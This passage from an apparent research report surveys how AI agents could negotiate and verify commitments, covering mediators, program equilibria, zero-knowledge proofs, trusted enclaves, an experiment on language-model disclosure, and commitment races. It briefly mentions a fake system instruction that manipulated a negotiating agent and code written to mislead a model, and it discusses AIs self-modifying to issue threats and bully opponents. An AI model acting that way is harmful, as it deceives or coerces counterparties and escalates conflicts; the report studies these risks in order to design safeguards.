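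The older protocols suggest a sensible design for a mediator that uses a language model. Klein and colleagues' mediator needed so many proposals partly because it changed clauses at random and the parties rejected many of its drafts. A language model could suggest changes that make commercial sense, such as pairing reserved capacity with a minimum order. It could also read the contract and identify which clauses probably affect each other, information that Robu and Klein's method requires. Ordinary code could count the votes and limit the overrides. But unlike random changes, the model's choice of drafts can steer the talks in one side's favour.

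### Doing without a trusted mediator

All of these protocols assume that both sides trust the mediator. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their mediator could favour one agent, because it can ignore votes. The limit on overrides only reduces this risk.

A trusted mediator may also be unavailable. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a trade fair where visitors' phones bargain with the stalls they pass. People come and go, and the sellers compete with each other, so it would be hard to find a mediator that every pair trusts. In the paper's method, which needs no mediator, each agent first searches its own preferences for a varied set of good offers. The agents then take turns sending several offers at once, and create new ones by combining parts of their own offers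 with parts of the other side's. This worked about as well as a similar method that examined every possible offer, while examining far fewer.

Klein and colleagues also found a way to replace their mediator. Each agent starts with two tokens. The agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and both state how strongly they support or oppose it. If the change would otherwise fail, they roll dice that both can see to decide whether to adopt it. An agent that overrides the other's rejection has to give the other agent a token, so an agent without tokens can't override. This method achieved the same 99% of the highest combined payoff and needed only about 200 proposals, because the agents suggested changes they wanted instead of random ones.

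This is strong evidence that two agents don't need a mediator just to search for a good contract. Without one, however, they lose confidentiality, because each agent sees how strongly the other favors or opposes each change. An agent that expects to negotiate with the same counterpart again may prefer to share this information only with a mediator.

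## Checking a commitment without seeing the whole policy

Two agents can find a good contract and still not sign it, because neither can be sure the other will keep it. The supplier in the previous section loses if it reserves factory capacity and the buyer never places its minimum order. The buyer loses if it promises the order and the supplier gives the capacity to someone else. Where no court can enforce both promises, each agent needs evidence of what the other's software will do.

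An agent's software is the most complete evidence of its commitment, but a counterparty that can read the software can exploit it. In the failed sale at the start of this report, the seller would have accepted 22.4 and the buyer would have paid 26.6. A buyer that could read the seller's instructions would offer 22.5 and keep 4.1 of the 4.2 surplus. Hiding the seller's minimum wouldn't help much if the buyer could run a private copy of the seller's agent, because it could try one price after another until the copy accepted. The parties therefore need a way to check the commitment without learning the rest of the agent's policy.

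### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out what full disclosure can achieve. Each player submits a program to choose its action, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2 under the payoffs from the section on delegation. A player that submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects. The rule works like the mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate, but the players build it into their own programs.

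Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least its threat value, the most it can secure when the others play to hold its payoff down. In Aumann's game of Chicken the threat value is 2, because a player whose opponent always dares does best to swerve. Two programs that each swerve against an exact copy and dare against anything else are therefore in equilibrium, and each player gets 6, compared with 5.25 from the best advice.

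The weakness is that the test requires an exact copy. If two developers write the same program but one adds a space, the test fails, and in a game of Chicken the two players collide.

A program can instead look at what the other one does. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Without the random cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so every program before it does too. A player that always defects against this program gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that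 such programs respond identically to opponents that act the same, so an extra space in an opponent's code no longer matters.

An agent can also look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies an agent that searches for such a proof, up to a set length, and cooperates only if it finds one. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. Two such agents can each prove that the other will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains for a similar agent.

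The limit on proof length can change whether an agent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also describe an agent that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues warn that the outcome of a single game between such agents can be hard to predict even when all the code is public.

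### Conditional promises

A commitment can depend on another commitment without anyone writing a program. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, gives a general model of this. Their working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* uses legal contracts as an example, since each side binds itself only if the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every seller makes this promise, each one's best strategy can be to charge the monopoly price, so conditional promises that help the parties can hurt their customers.

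Such promises can be circular. If two agents each promise to cooperate only if the other's promise commits it to cooperating, the promises don't determine what either will do. Kalai and co-authors avoid this by having each player choose a commitment device with a fixed response to every device the other might choose. Players can also decline to commit.

This still requires the players to reveal their devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) reduces the disclosure to a single move. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both agents to propose cooperation and commit to it, and neither learns what the other would do in any other situation.

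In simulations, agents trained this way earned more than agents trained with several other methods, including one that used a mediator. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the environment enforces the agreed actions. In practice, someone has to enforce them, and a third party could do so without learning either agent's strategy.

### Revealing secrets on condition

Verification can also solve the problem of private information. In the dispute over the pie, the best mediator still let 12.5% of disputes end in war, because it had to deter weak parties from claiming to be strong. If the parties could prove their strength, they could split the pie 70/30 when only one was strong and equally otherwise, and nobody would gain by fighting. Strong parties would want to prove their strength, so staying silent would reveal weakness, an effect economists call unravelling.

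Unravelling can fail when proving one thing reveals another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the rival would gain 0.2 by attacking the right one and lose 0.3 by attacking the wrong one. The rival won't attack on a guess, since it would lose 0.05 on average, but it will attack after an inspection. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, and war can follow because the rival underestimates its strength.

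The solution is for each country to use a commitment device that reveals its secrets and carries out the agreed settlement only if the other country's device is committed to the same settlement, which includes leaving the weak point alone. If one country submits a different device, that country learns nothing and the other punishes it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like this can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each type of player at least what it could expect if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets. The outcome doesn't have to make honesty each party's best choice, because the devices reveal true information or none. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is therefore no obstacle to a sale if the buyer and seller can prove their limits.

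They also show how ordinary programs could do this without requiring an exact copy. Their program resembles Oesterheld's and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A player who submits a different program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

The assumptions are very strong, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present AI system or human institution is transparent enough to meet them. An agent that shares its code may also reveal its secrets before the other side has met any condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box where they can read each other fully but can report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. Developers would also have to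 coordinate, because an agent can't rely on a commitment it doesn't know how to read.

### What a third party could attest

A promise made by software raises three separate questions: which program is making it, how that program behaves, and whether it controls the real action. The table applies these questions to the supplier's promise to reserve capacity.

| | What the buyer needs to know | What a third party could attest |
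|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The supplier is running the program it committed to | The running code has the same digital fingerprint as that program |
| **Property** | The program reserves capacity whenever the minimum order arrives | A valid proof exists, or the program passed specified tests |
| **Control** | The factory follows this program's instructions and nobody else can override them | The program alone holds the key to the booking system, or inspectors found the capacity reserved |

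All of these questions need good answers, because the supplier might prove that a program is honest and then run a different one, or run the right program and let a manager cancel its bookings.

A trusted auditor could check all of this by reading everything, but would then hold the supplier's secrets. Cryptography can prove properties without an auditor, and special hardware can identify a program without showing its data to the machine's operators. Someone usually still has to look after the account, key or physical object that controls the action.

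### Proving a property of a hidden rule

Goethe once tried to find out how much a publisher would pay for his work. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells this story and shows how to run such a sale without the lawyer.

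The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The seller first publishes a locked version of its rule, together with a proof that the rule has some property, such as making honesty the buyer's best choice. The buyer then reports what the item is worth to it. Finally, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the locked rule.

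In one example, the seller sells the item in two halves, each a 50% chance of getting it, at secret prices s₁ and s₂. If half of the buyer's reported value is below s₁, the buyer gets nothing. If half the reported value is at least s₁ but below s₂, the buyer pays s₁ for a 50% chance. Otherwise, the buyer pays s₁ + s₂ and gets the item for certain.

Suppose s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 5, and the item is worth 8 to the buyer. An honest buyer pays 2 for a 50% chance of getting the item, which is worth 4, and so gains 2. If it claimed a value of 10, it would get the item for 7 and gain only 1. If the prices were reversed, an honest buyer would get nothing, because the chance would cost 5 and still be worth only 4, while a buyer claiming 10 would again gain 1. Canetti and colleagues prove that honesty is always best exactly when s₁ is no greater than s₂. The seller therefore only has to prove this inequality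 and can keep both prices secret.

To lock a price, the seller writes it in binary and locks each digit. Everyone knows two numbers, g and h. For each digit, the seller picks a secret random number ρ, computes g^ρ for a 0 or h^ρ for a 1, and publishes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. It can later unlock the digit by revealing ρ.

For example, let the prime be 7, with g = 2 and h = 4. If the seller publishes 4, the digit could be 0, since 2² = 4, or 1, since 4¹ = 4. The buyer learns nothing about the digit, but the seller can cheat by unlocking it as either 0 or 1. With a prime hundreds of digits long, the published number hides the digit just as well, but nobody knows a practical way for the seller to find a second ρ that would unlock it as the other digit.

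The seller can then compare the hidden prices digit by digit in binary, where 2 is 010 and 5 is 101. Reading from left to right, the first price is no greater than the second if every position meets at least one of three conditions: the first price has a 0 there, the second has a 1 there, or the first had a 0 and the second a 1 at some earlier position. For each position, the seller proves that it knows the secret numbers for at least one of these conditions, without showing which.

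Canetti and colleagues prove that the approach works for any rule that a computer can run, with any number of players. Their guarantees depend on standard assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers to solve, and allow a negligible chance of failure. A large quantum computer would break the version described here. The simple examples need so little computation that a smartwatch could run them.

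The same tools would suit a mediator that only recommends actions. An earlier version of the paper covered a correlated equilibrium in which the players never see the odds. Whoever chose the odds would prove that each player does best by obeying and that the draw was fair. A mediator for the pie dispute would need more, because it has to hide the parties' reports and also prove that it followed its rule. Canetti and colleagues' main method hides the rule but not the reports. They note that hiding both is possible but gives the players more ways to behave strategically.

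### What nobody can yet prove

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement, such as "s₁ is no greater than s₂". "This agent will negotiate in good faith" isn't exact enough. A proof can also mislead if it proves the wrong statement. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer wants a forklift, and a seller whose product is actually an elephant proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol.

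Neural networks make the problem much harder. Lin and colleagues note that a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. They also point out that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour. It may still be possible to prove how a program behaves if it was written to be easy to check.

Lin and colleagues therefore have agents write their policies as readable code, which a language model interprets for the other side. The model then writes a reply and improves it using the results. This worked in simple coordination games and in a small grid world where agents gathered food together. But a language model's reading of a program doesn't prove what the program will do, and a hostile developer could write code that misleads the model.

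For now, proving something about a small program around the network is more realistic. Suppose a buyer's agent runs on a language model, but every payment passes through a few lines of code that block anything above 26. The buyer can prove that the agent will never pay more, whatever the model writes. A promise to deliver goods once payment arrives could work the same way. Promises about tone, effort or behaviour in situations nobody has listed can't be proved this way, and they may matter most in a dispute between powerful agents.

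### Trusted hardware and the disclosure problem

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that runs code in isolation and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This proof is called an attestation. An enclave can also protect information that is too complicated for a zero-knowledge proof.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies enclaves to an old problem in the sale of ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention without knowing what it is, but once the inventor has explained it, the investor has no reason to pay. In the eighteenth century, the clockmaker John Harrison worked out how to find longitude at sea, then spent forty years trying to collect his reward from officials who had already seen his solution.

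In the model, an invention has a value ω between 0 and 1, which only the inventor knows. Without the investor, the inventor can earn a fraction α of this value. The investor can take whatever the inventor discloses and pay nothing, so the inventor discloses nothing. If ω = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the inventor gets 0.4, the investor gets nothing, and the other 0.4 is lost.

Each side sends an agent into the enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the investor's agent evaluates it, and the two agree on a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either walks away or time runs out, it deletes everything. The agents split the gain equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution, so the price is (1 + α)/2 × ω. In the example, the price is 0.6, which leaves the investor with 0.2. Both do better than without the enclave. Stephenson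 and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents make no mistakes, full disclosure followed by a sale is the only equilibrium.

This lets the investor's agent examine the whole invention and notice things that separate proofs about it could miss. A proof can also reveal too much, because knowing that something is possible may help a rival. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped competing programmes even without details.

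**Hardware flaws.** Real enclaves have had security flaws, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to get around its protection. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that any k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance that a provider's breach is detected and C the penalty each provider pays if the theft comes to light. The secret is safe from them if its value is no more than

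k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

If p is 50% and the penalty is $1 million, one enclave can protect a secret worth up to $1 million, while a scheme that can be broken only if three enclaves collude can protect one worth up to $21 million. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor can still disclose part of it.

This calculation is optimistic. It assumes that each breach has an independent chance of detection, but a flaw in a widely used chip could open several enclaves at once without leaving a trace. It also assumes that the thief fears the penalty, which a foreign intelligence service may not. Enclaves therefore look much more suitable for a commercial sale than for a dispute in which a leaked secret could decide a war.

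**Agent errors.** The investor's agent may also offer the wrong price. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses and the sale falls through. If it offers too much, a budget cap limits the loss. In an example where the inventor's share is 60% and the most valuable invention is worth 1, the investor's expected gain reaches zero when the maximum error is 0.4 without a cap and 0.6 with one.

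The cap helps, but in the model it equals the value of the invention, which the investor doesn't know in advance. A real investor would have to set a rougher limit or have the enclave calculate one after seeing the invention. The model also treats errors as random, while the inventor's agent has an incentive to cause errors in its own favour. The fake system instruction in the MIT competition worked by exploiting the other agent, and an enclave would protect the conversation without stopping that kind of attack.

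### Do language models respond to the evidence?

An enclave helps only if the agents inside are willing to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first tried the idea in an app that matched people by their private profiles, but they couldn't score the results reliably. They then tried it in the board game Diplomacy, where players make secret alliances. They expected confidential negotiations to produce more alliances, but the language models formed fewer and weaker ones.

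The researchers then ran a simpler test in March 2026. A buyer's agent asked about an invention, and one of ten language models replied for the seller. In some prompts the model was told that the conversation was in an enclave, and in others that it was not. In two versions, the model could also call a tool that reported whether the enclave's attestation had passed. The researchers used ten inventions and repeated each case five times, for 2,000 replies. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

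| | No enclave | Told it is in an enclave | Told, and attestation passes | Told, but attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| **Average of all ten models** | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed attestation, but a successful one had no consistent effect. With a successful attestation, seven models disclosed more than with the prompt statement alone, three disclosed less, and the average rose by only 0.023. An unsupported sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect, which is worrying because anyone who controls the prompt can write one.

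Instead of a real enclave, the study used a tool that returned "true" or "false". A model that stays cautious after a pass may be acting sensibly, since it can't tell whether the tool's answer is genuine. Disclosure is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a model understands its situation. Most of the models have newer successors, which may respond differently.

The results still suggest that the language model shouldn't judge the hardware. Ordinary software run by the principal can check the attestation and send secrets to the enclave only if the check passes. The principal can then tell its agent how much to reveal. The model no longer has to make the hardest judgement, though the agent still has to follow the instruction.

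### A language-model mediator in an enclave

The same hardware could run a mediator. Both sides would first approve its code, including the language model and its instructions. Each would then encrypt its true position so that only the enclave could read it. The model would look for an agreement that satisfies both and return either proposed terms or a message that it had found no deal, in which case the enclave would delete what the two sides had sent.

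Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic alternative that lets several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs. It works well for an exact question, such as whether a buyer's limit is above a seller's, but is much less practical for a position such as "we can deliver in March if you drop the exclusivity clause, unless our second factory opens late". A language model can interpret such conditions and suggest terms that neither side had considered, as GPT-4.1 did for people selling web domains.

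The enclave would keep the operator from reading the reports or secretly replacing the model. It wouldn't show that the approved model is neutral or give the parties a reason to be honest. A buyer whose limit is 26.6 could still tell the mediator that it is 24. Having the enclave read the buyer's agent directly might not help, because the principal could give the agent a false limit before sending it in.

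Evidence could solve this for some kinds of information. A company could show the mediator signed invoices, test results or the documents behind a legal claim, knowing the other side would never see them. In the pie dispute, a mediator that could verify both sides' strength wouldn't need to quit or hide anything, and could propose terms that avoid war in every case. Principals can document their costs or capacity much more easily than how much a deal is worth to them, so an enclave should help more with disputes over strength than with haggling over price.

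The answer itself can also leak information. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller's limit lies in a range 20 wide, and can ask as often as it likes whether a deal is possible at a given price. Each answer lets it halve the range, so after seven questions it knows the limit to within 0.16. The enclave would have to restrict the number of attempts or make the parties' offers binding, and remember earlier sessions even though it deletes their contents.

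This kind of mediator is still a proposal. The experiments described so far tested its parts separately, and none combined confidential reports from rival agents, a language-model mediator and a real enclave.

### Actions outside the verified program

Even perfect evidence about a program may reveal little about what its principal will do. Clifton's research agenda, in the version the Effective Altruism Foundation published online, describes two robots playing the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program and see that it will choose to cooperate. But unless something guarantees that the program controls the robot's finger, the robot may still press "defect".

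Digital actions are the easiest to secure. If an enclave holds the only key to an account, only the approved program can release payments from it. The sale of an invention works well because the enclave itself can exchange the information for the money. By contrast, if a supplier promises to keep factory capacity free for six months, the enclave can send the booking, but only an inspector or a reliable sensor can confirm that the machines are still available.

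Promises not to do something are even harder to check. A company could prove that its negotiating agent will never approach a rival buyer and then have a second agent do so. A country could verify the program that controls one weapon and keep another weapon secret. A third party has to know about everything the principal could use to break the promise, which requires far more access than checking one program.

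The research agenda suggests that physical zero-knowledge proofs, procedures that show an object has some property without revealing its design, might help. They could let an inspector confirm what a declared object is, but they can't show that the principal has declared everything. For promises of this kind, the parties would still need inspections, penalties or a settlement that each side prefers to keep.

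## Commitment races and whether a mediator can stop them

An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will stick to a demand or carry out a threat. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it whatever happens. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both build one during that delay, their demands add up to 120% and neither can back down.

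In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the other does, so both may lock in incompatible demands. Better verification shortens the delay before an agent can confirm the other's commitment, but it also makes winning more valuable, because the loser can no longer hope that the winner is bluffing.

### Kokotajlo's argument

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why the danger may be hard to avoid. It starts with agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because they give in to a credible threat, however outrageous, if resisting would have worse consequences, and bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating.

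When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve. Similarly, if one agent irrevocably claims most of a pie, the other must either accept the remainder or fight.

In a commitment race, it matters whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not which agent commits first in time. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment to which its best reply is to yield, so it has a reason to commit before it investigates. Both agents therefore have an incentive to commit while they know little about each other and have barely considered the consequences.

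Two agents that make commitments without knowing about each other can cause a disaster that neither wanted, even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that modify themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the section on contracts, two firms divided 10 points, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave A 6.25 while the Nash solution gave B 5. If each firm committed to the rule it preferred, their demands would total 11.25, and each would consider the other a bully.

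Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AIs may not yet be wise enough to see this danger and choose better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit earlier than they should. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each benefits from going early.

A second objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can make a devastating commitment simply by changing its code, and can convince others that the commitment is real more easily than a person can. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to worry about their reputation. People also do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority can stop them, and AIs ought to do better.

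Others argue that an AI foolish enough to fall for the argument "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar ones and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes they are right but wouldn't count on it.

The argument shows that agents face pressure to commit early, but not how strong that pressure is. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation matters more in most ordinary dealings, so a purchasing agent that deals with the same suppliers every week has little reason to race. The danger is greatest in a one-off dispute with very high stakes. Developers could also build agents that refuse to give in to threats, which would make bullying pointless. But these agents can still fight over what counts as bullying, as the example of the two bargaining solutions shows.

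### The claim that races are easy to solve

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could think for as long as it liked before making a commitment, provided it refused to look at its opponent's commitment until it had made its own. Since its opponent could do the same, neither would gain by committing first. Each would have to guess what the other was likely to demand and choose a commitment compatible with that demand.

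The guesses might not match exactly, so the post adds a graduated punishment. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share ends up short of 51%. They start with 50% each and end up with 47%, so they lose only a little when their claims overlap slightly.

The second part of the punishment discourages agents from gambling on a high claim. Without it, an agent would lose nothing by asking for too much. If it claimed 70%, it would still get 49% against an opponent that claimed 51%, and it would get the full 70% against one that claimed only 30%.

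However, the damage grows quickly with the size of the overlap. If both agents claim d% and punish each other in the same way, each gets (200 − 3d)% of the pie. Each gets 20% when both claim 60%, and nothing when both claim about 67%. The method therefore depends on both sides guessing well.

The post's author began to doubt the argument within days. On 13 April 2025, the author noted that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent's threats to work, and gave the solution a 75% chance of working. On 16 April, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent decides to yield to any opponent that locked in an ultimatum before it could have known about this decision. The exception seems harmless, because it can't have encouraged that opponent, and it avoids a fight. But if agents reason this way, an opponent can win by blindly locking in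 an ultimatum, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thinks that graduated punishments could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter on the post pointed out that agents can also deter unfair demands by refusing them, even if they then get nothing. They don't have to refuse every time. If an agent considers 50% fair and its opponent demands 60%, the agent can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The opponent then gets slightly less than 50% on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. This is a good defence when both sides agree on what is fair. If the opponent believes it deserves 60% and keeps demanding it, the two fail to reach a deal about one time in six.

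### What a third party could do

Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed a mediator for commitment races. Kokotajlo doesn't suggest one, and the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a central server only as the setting for an example. But several of the mediator's jobs described in earlier sections would be useful here.

A third party could keep a trusted record of who committed first. In the 60% dispute, the second agent would then know that it was too late to win and could settle for 40%. But a record alone would reward speed, so agents would rush to commit as soon as it opened.

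The third party could also check whether demands are compatible. A conflict is obvious when both sides claim 60% of one resource, but two agents may not notice that clause 12 of one commitment conflicts with clause 47 of another. A warning helps only if the agents can still change their commitments, so these would have to stay revocable for a time.

The agents may not be able to arrange this for themselves. Each could commit to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that if an opponent can see that an agent will back down from a clash, the opponent can exploit this by demanding more, so each agent may prefer an unconditional demand. A third party could help by imposing the same waiting period on everyone, so that no agent looks weak for accepting it.

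Finally, the agents could submit sealed conditional offers for the third party to open at the same time. An agent might demand 60% but agree to 50% if the other's offer has the same terms. Neither can respond to the other's offer before submitting its own, so neither gains by being quick.

### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol combines a record of the order in which agents made commitments, a waiting period and sealed decisions. Its name comes from a version of Chicken in which the steering wheel a driver throws away comes back, giving the driver one last chance to catch it. The protocol needs a shared system where agents can publish commitments and agree on when each one appeared, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body.

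The protocol's example is a game of Chicken in which a driver who swerves hits a bush and ruins the car's paint.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
| **A dares** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

It has three basic rules.

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| **A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, which nobody can shorten.** | If agents could end the wait early, they would race to do so. |
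| **Before the wait ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.** | An agent can't frighten its opponent by proving in advance that it will go ahead. |
| **A decision can depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's waiting period ends first.** | The agent that committed later has a safe way to yield, and both know which agent that is. |

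To seal a decision, the agent combines it with random data and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the two. Nobody can work out the decision from the hash, but once the agent reveals the decision, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

Suppose the cars will collide in three minutes and the waiting period is one minute. A commits to daring one second after the start. B does the same a second later, before it has seen A's commitment. In ordinary Chicken, both would lose 100. Under the protocol, after 53 seconds B submits a sealed decision to withdraw if A goes ahead. After 55 seconds, A submits a sealed decision to go ahead. When they reveal their decisions, A's commitment stands and B swerves, so A gets 10 and B loses 20.

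B's conditional decision is the best reply to anything A might do. With it, B loses 20 instead of 100 if A goes ahead, and gains 10 if A withdraws. B could still choose to dare unconditionally and hope that A withdraws, but A can't see the sealed decision. With these payoffs, A does better to go ahead unless it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that B will dare regardless.

The result is much better than a crash but still poor, because both agents chose their commitments in the first two seconds. Suppose B realises after 37 seconds that both cars could stop, with B publicly admitting that A is the braver driver and paying A one point. This would leave A with 11 and B with −1. To accept, A has to give up its commitment to dare, and it needs to know that B won't then go back on the offer. But under the third rule, A's decision can't depend on B's offer, because the offer's waiting period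 ends later.

A fourth rule solves this by letting B permit A to make its decision depend on the later offer. A can refuse the permission, so it can hold out for more. B would be better off giving A anything up to 20 points than swerving, so they have a wide range to bargain over and may run out of time before they agree. The protocol would therefore need a deadline for new offers and a shorter waiting time before A could refuse one.

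The protocol works by forbidding certain commitments, such as those that become binding immediately, and its greatest weakness is that agents can make them on another system. Participants could agree to penalise this, but imposing a penalty burdens whoever does it, so each participant would rather leave it to others. They would also find it easier to identify a forbidden smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, than a leader who has staked their reputation on not backing down.

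An agent can also cheat by using a proxy. It publicly announces that it will go ahead, then pays an intermediary to add the random data and submit the sealed decision. Nobody else can prove what the decision is, so nobody can cancel the commitment. But if the intermediary is known to be reliable, everyone believes the announcement. The agent has then made its threat credible before the waiting period ends, which the second rule is meant to prevent.

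Reputation causes a similar problem. An agent may ignore the protocol's safe option and dare anyway, so that future opponents will yield even when they committed first. Making all agents anonymous would stop this but would also remove the rewards for behaving well. Wiping only the identities of ruthless agents wouldn't work either, because a new identity would then suggest a ruthless past.

Even if everyone follows the rules, there is still a race at the start to commit first. In the example, committing one second earlier leaves A 30 points better off than B. A mediator could reduce this advantage by drawing lots for priority among all commitments that arrive in the same minute. Each driver would then have an expected payoff of −5 before the draw, and neither would benefit from a faster connection.

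### When agents disagree about fairness

A waiting period helps agents that committed too hastily, but some agents will disagree however long they wait. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose developers trained them separately, with different ideas of a fair outcome. One idea is to maximise the total payoff, and another also takes inequality into account. The paper calls a clash between such ideas normative disagreement.

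In one study, independently trained agents played simple games with each other. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game with coins, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several good outcomes that favoured different players, agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse with a new partner than with the one they had trained with. Agents with different ideas of fairness did much worse.

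One of these games shows how a disagreement can turn into a conflict. Two agents moved around a grid where some coins paid out only if both stepped on them together. Always taking these coins gave the highest total payoff but benefited one agent more than the other. An agent trained to care about inequality would therefore sometimes let the worse-off agent take a coin for itself. An agent trained to maximise the total could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

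Each agent then received a list of acceptable standards instead of a single one. Before punishing its partner, an agent checked whether the partner was simply following a different standard, and if so, it picked again from its own list. This greatly improved cooperation. In the simplest game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent can lose out. If one agent accepts both standards and the other accepts only the one that suits it, they use the stubborn agent's standard. If both are stubborn, they fail to cooperate. Deciding how many standards to accept is therefore a game of Chicken, and an agent could enter a commitment race by locking in a short list.

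A mediator could collect the lists in private and pick a standard that appears on both, so that neither agent has to show the other how flexible it is. An agent could still list only its favourite. When the lists don't overlap, the mediator could toss a coin between the two favourites, but even this isn't neutral, because in one of the games a coin toss between the two good outcomes gave the Nash bargaining solution, which is a third idea of fairness.

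These experiments used small learning programs in games where both agents knew each other's payoffs. Language models can discuss what is fair and may be better at recognising an honest disagreement. But principals in real disputes often hide what they want, which makes an honest disagreement harder to tell from a greedy demand.

### Keeping the demands but reducing the damage

The agents may not need to agree on what is fair if they can reduce the harm from failing to agree. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents keep making the same demands, but less damage results when those demands conflict.

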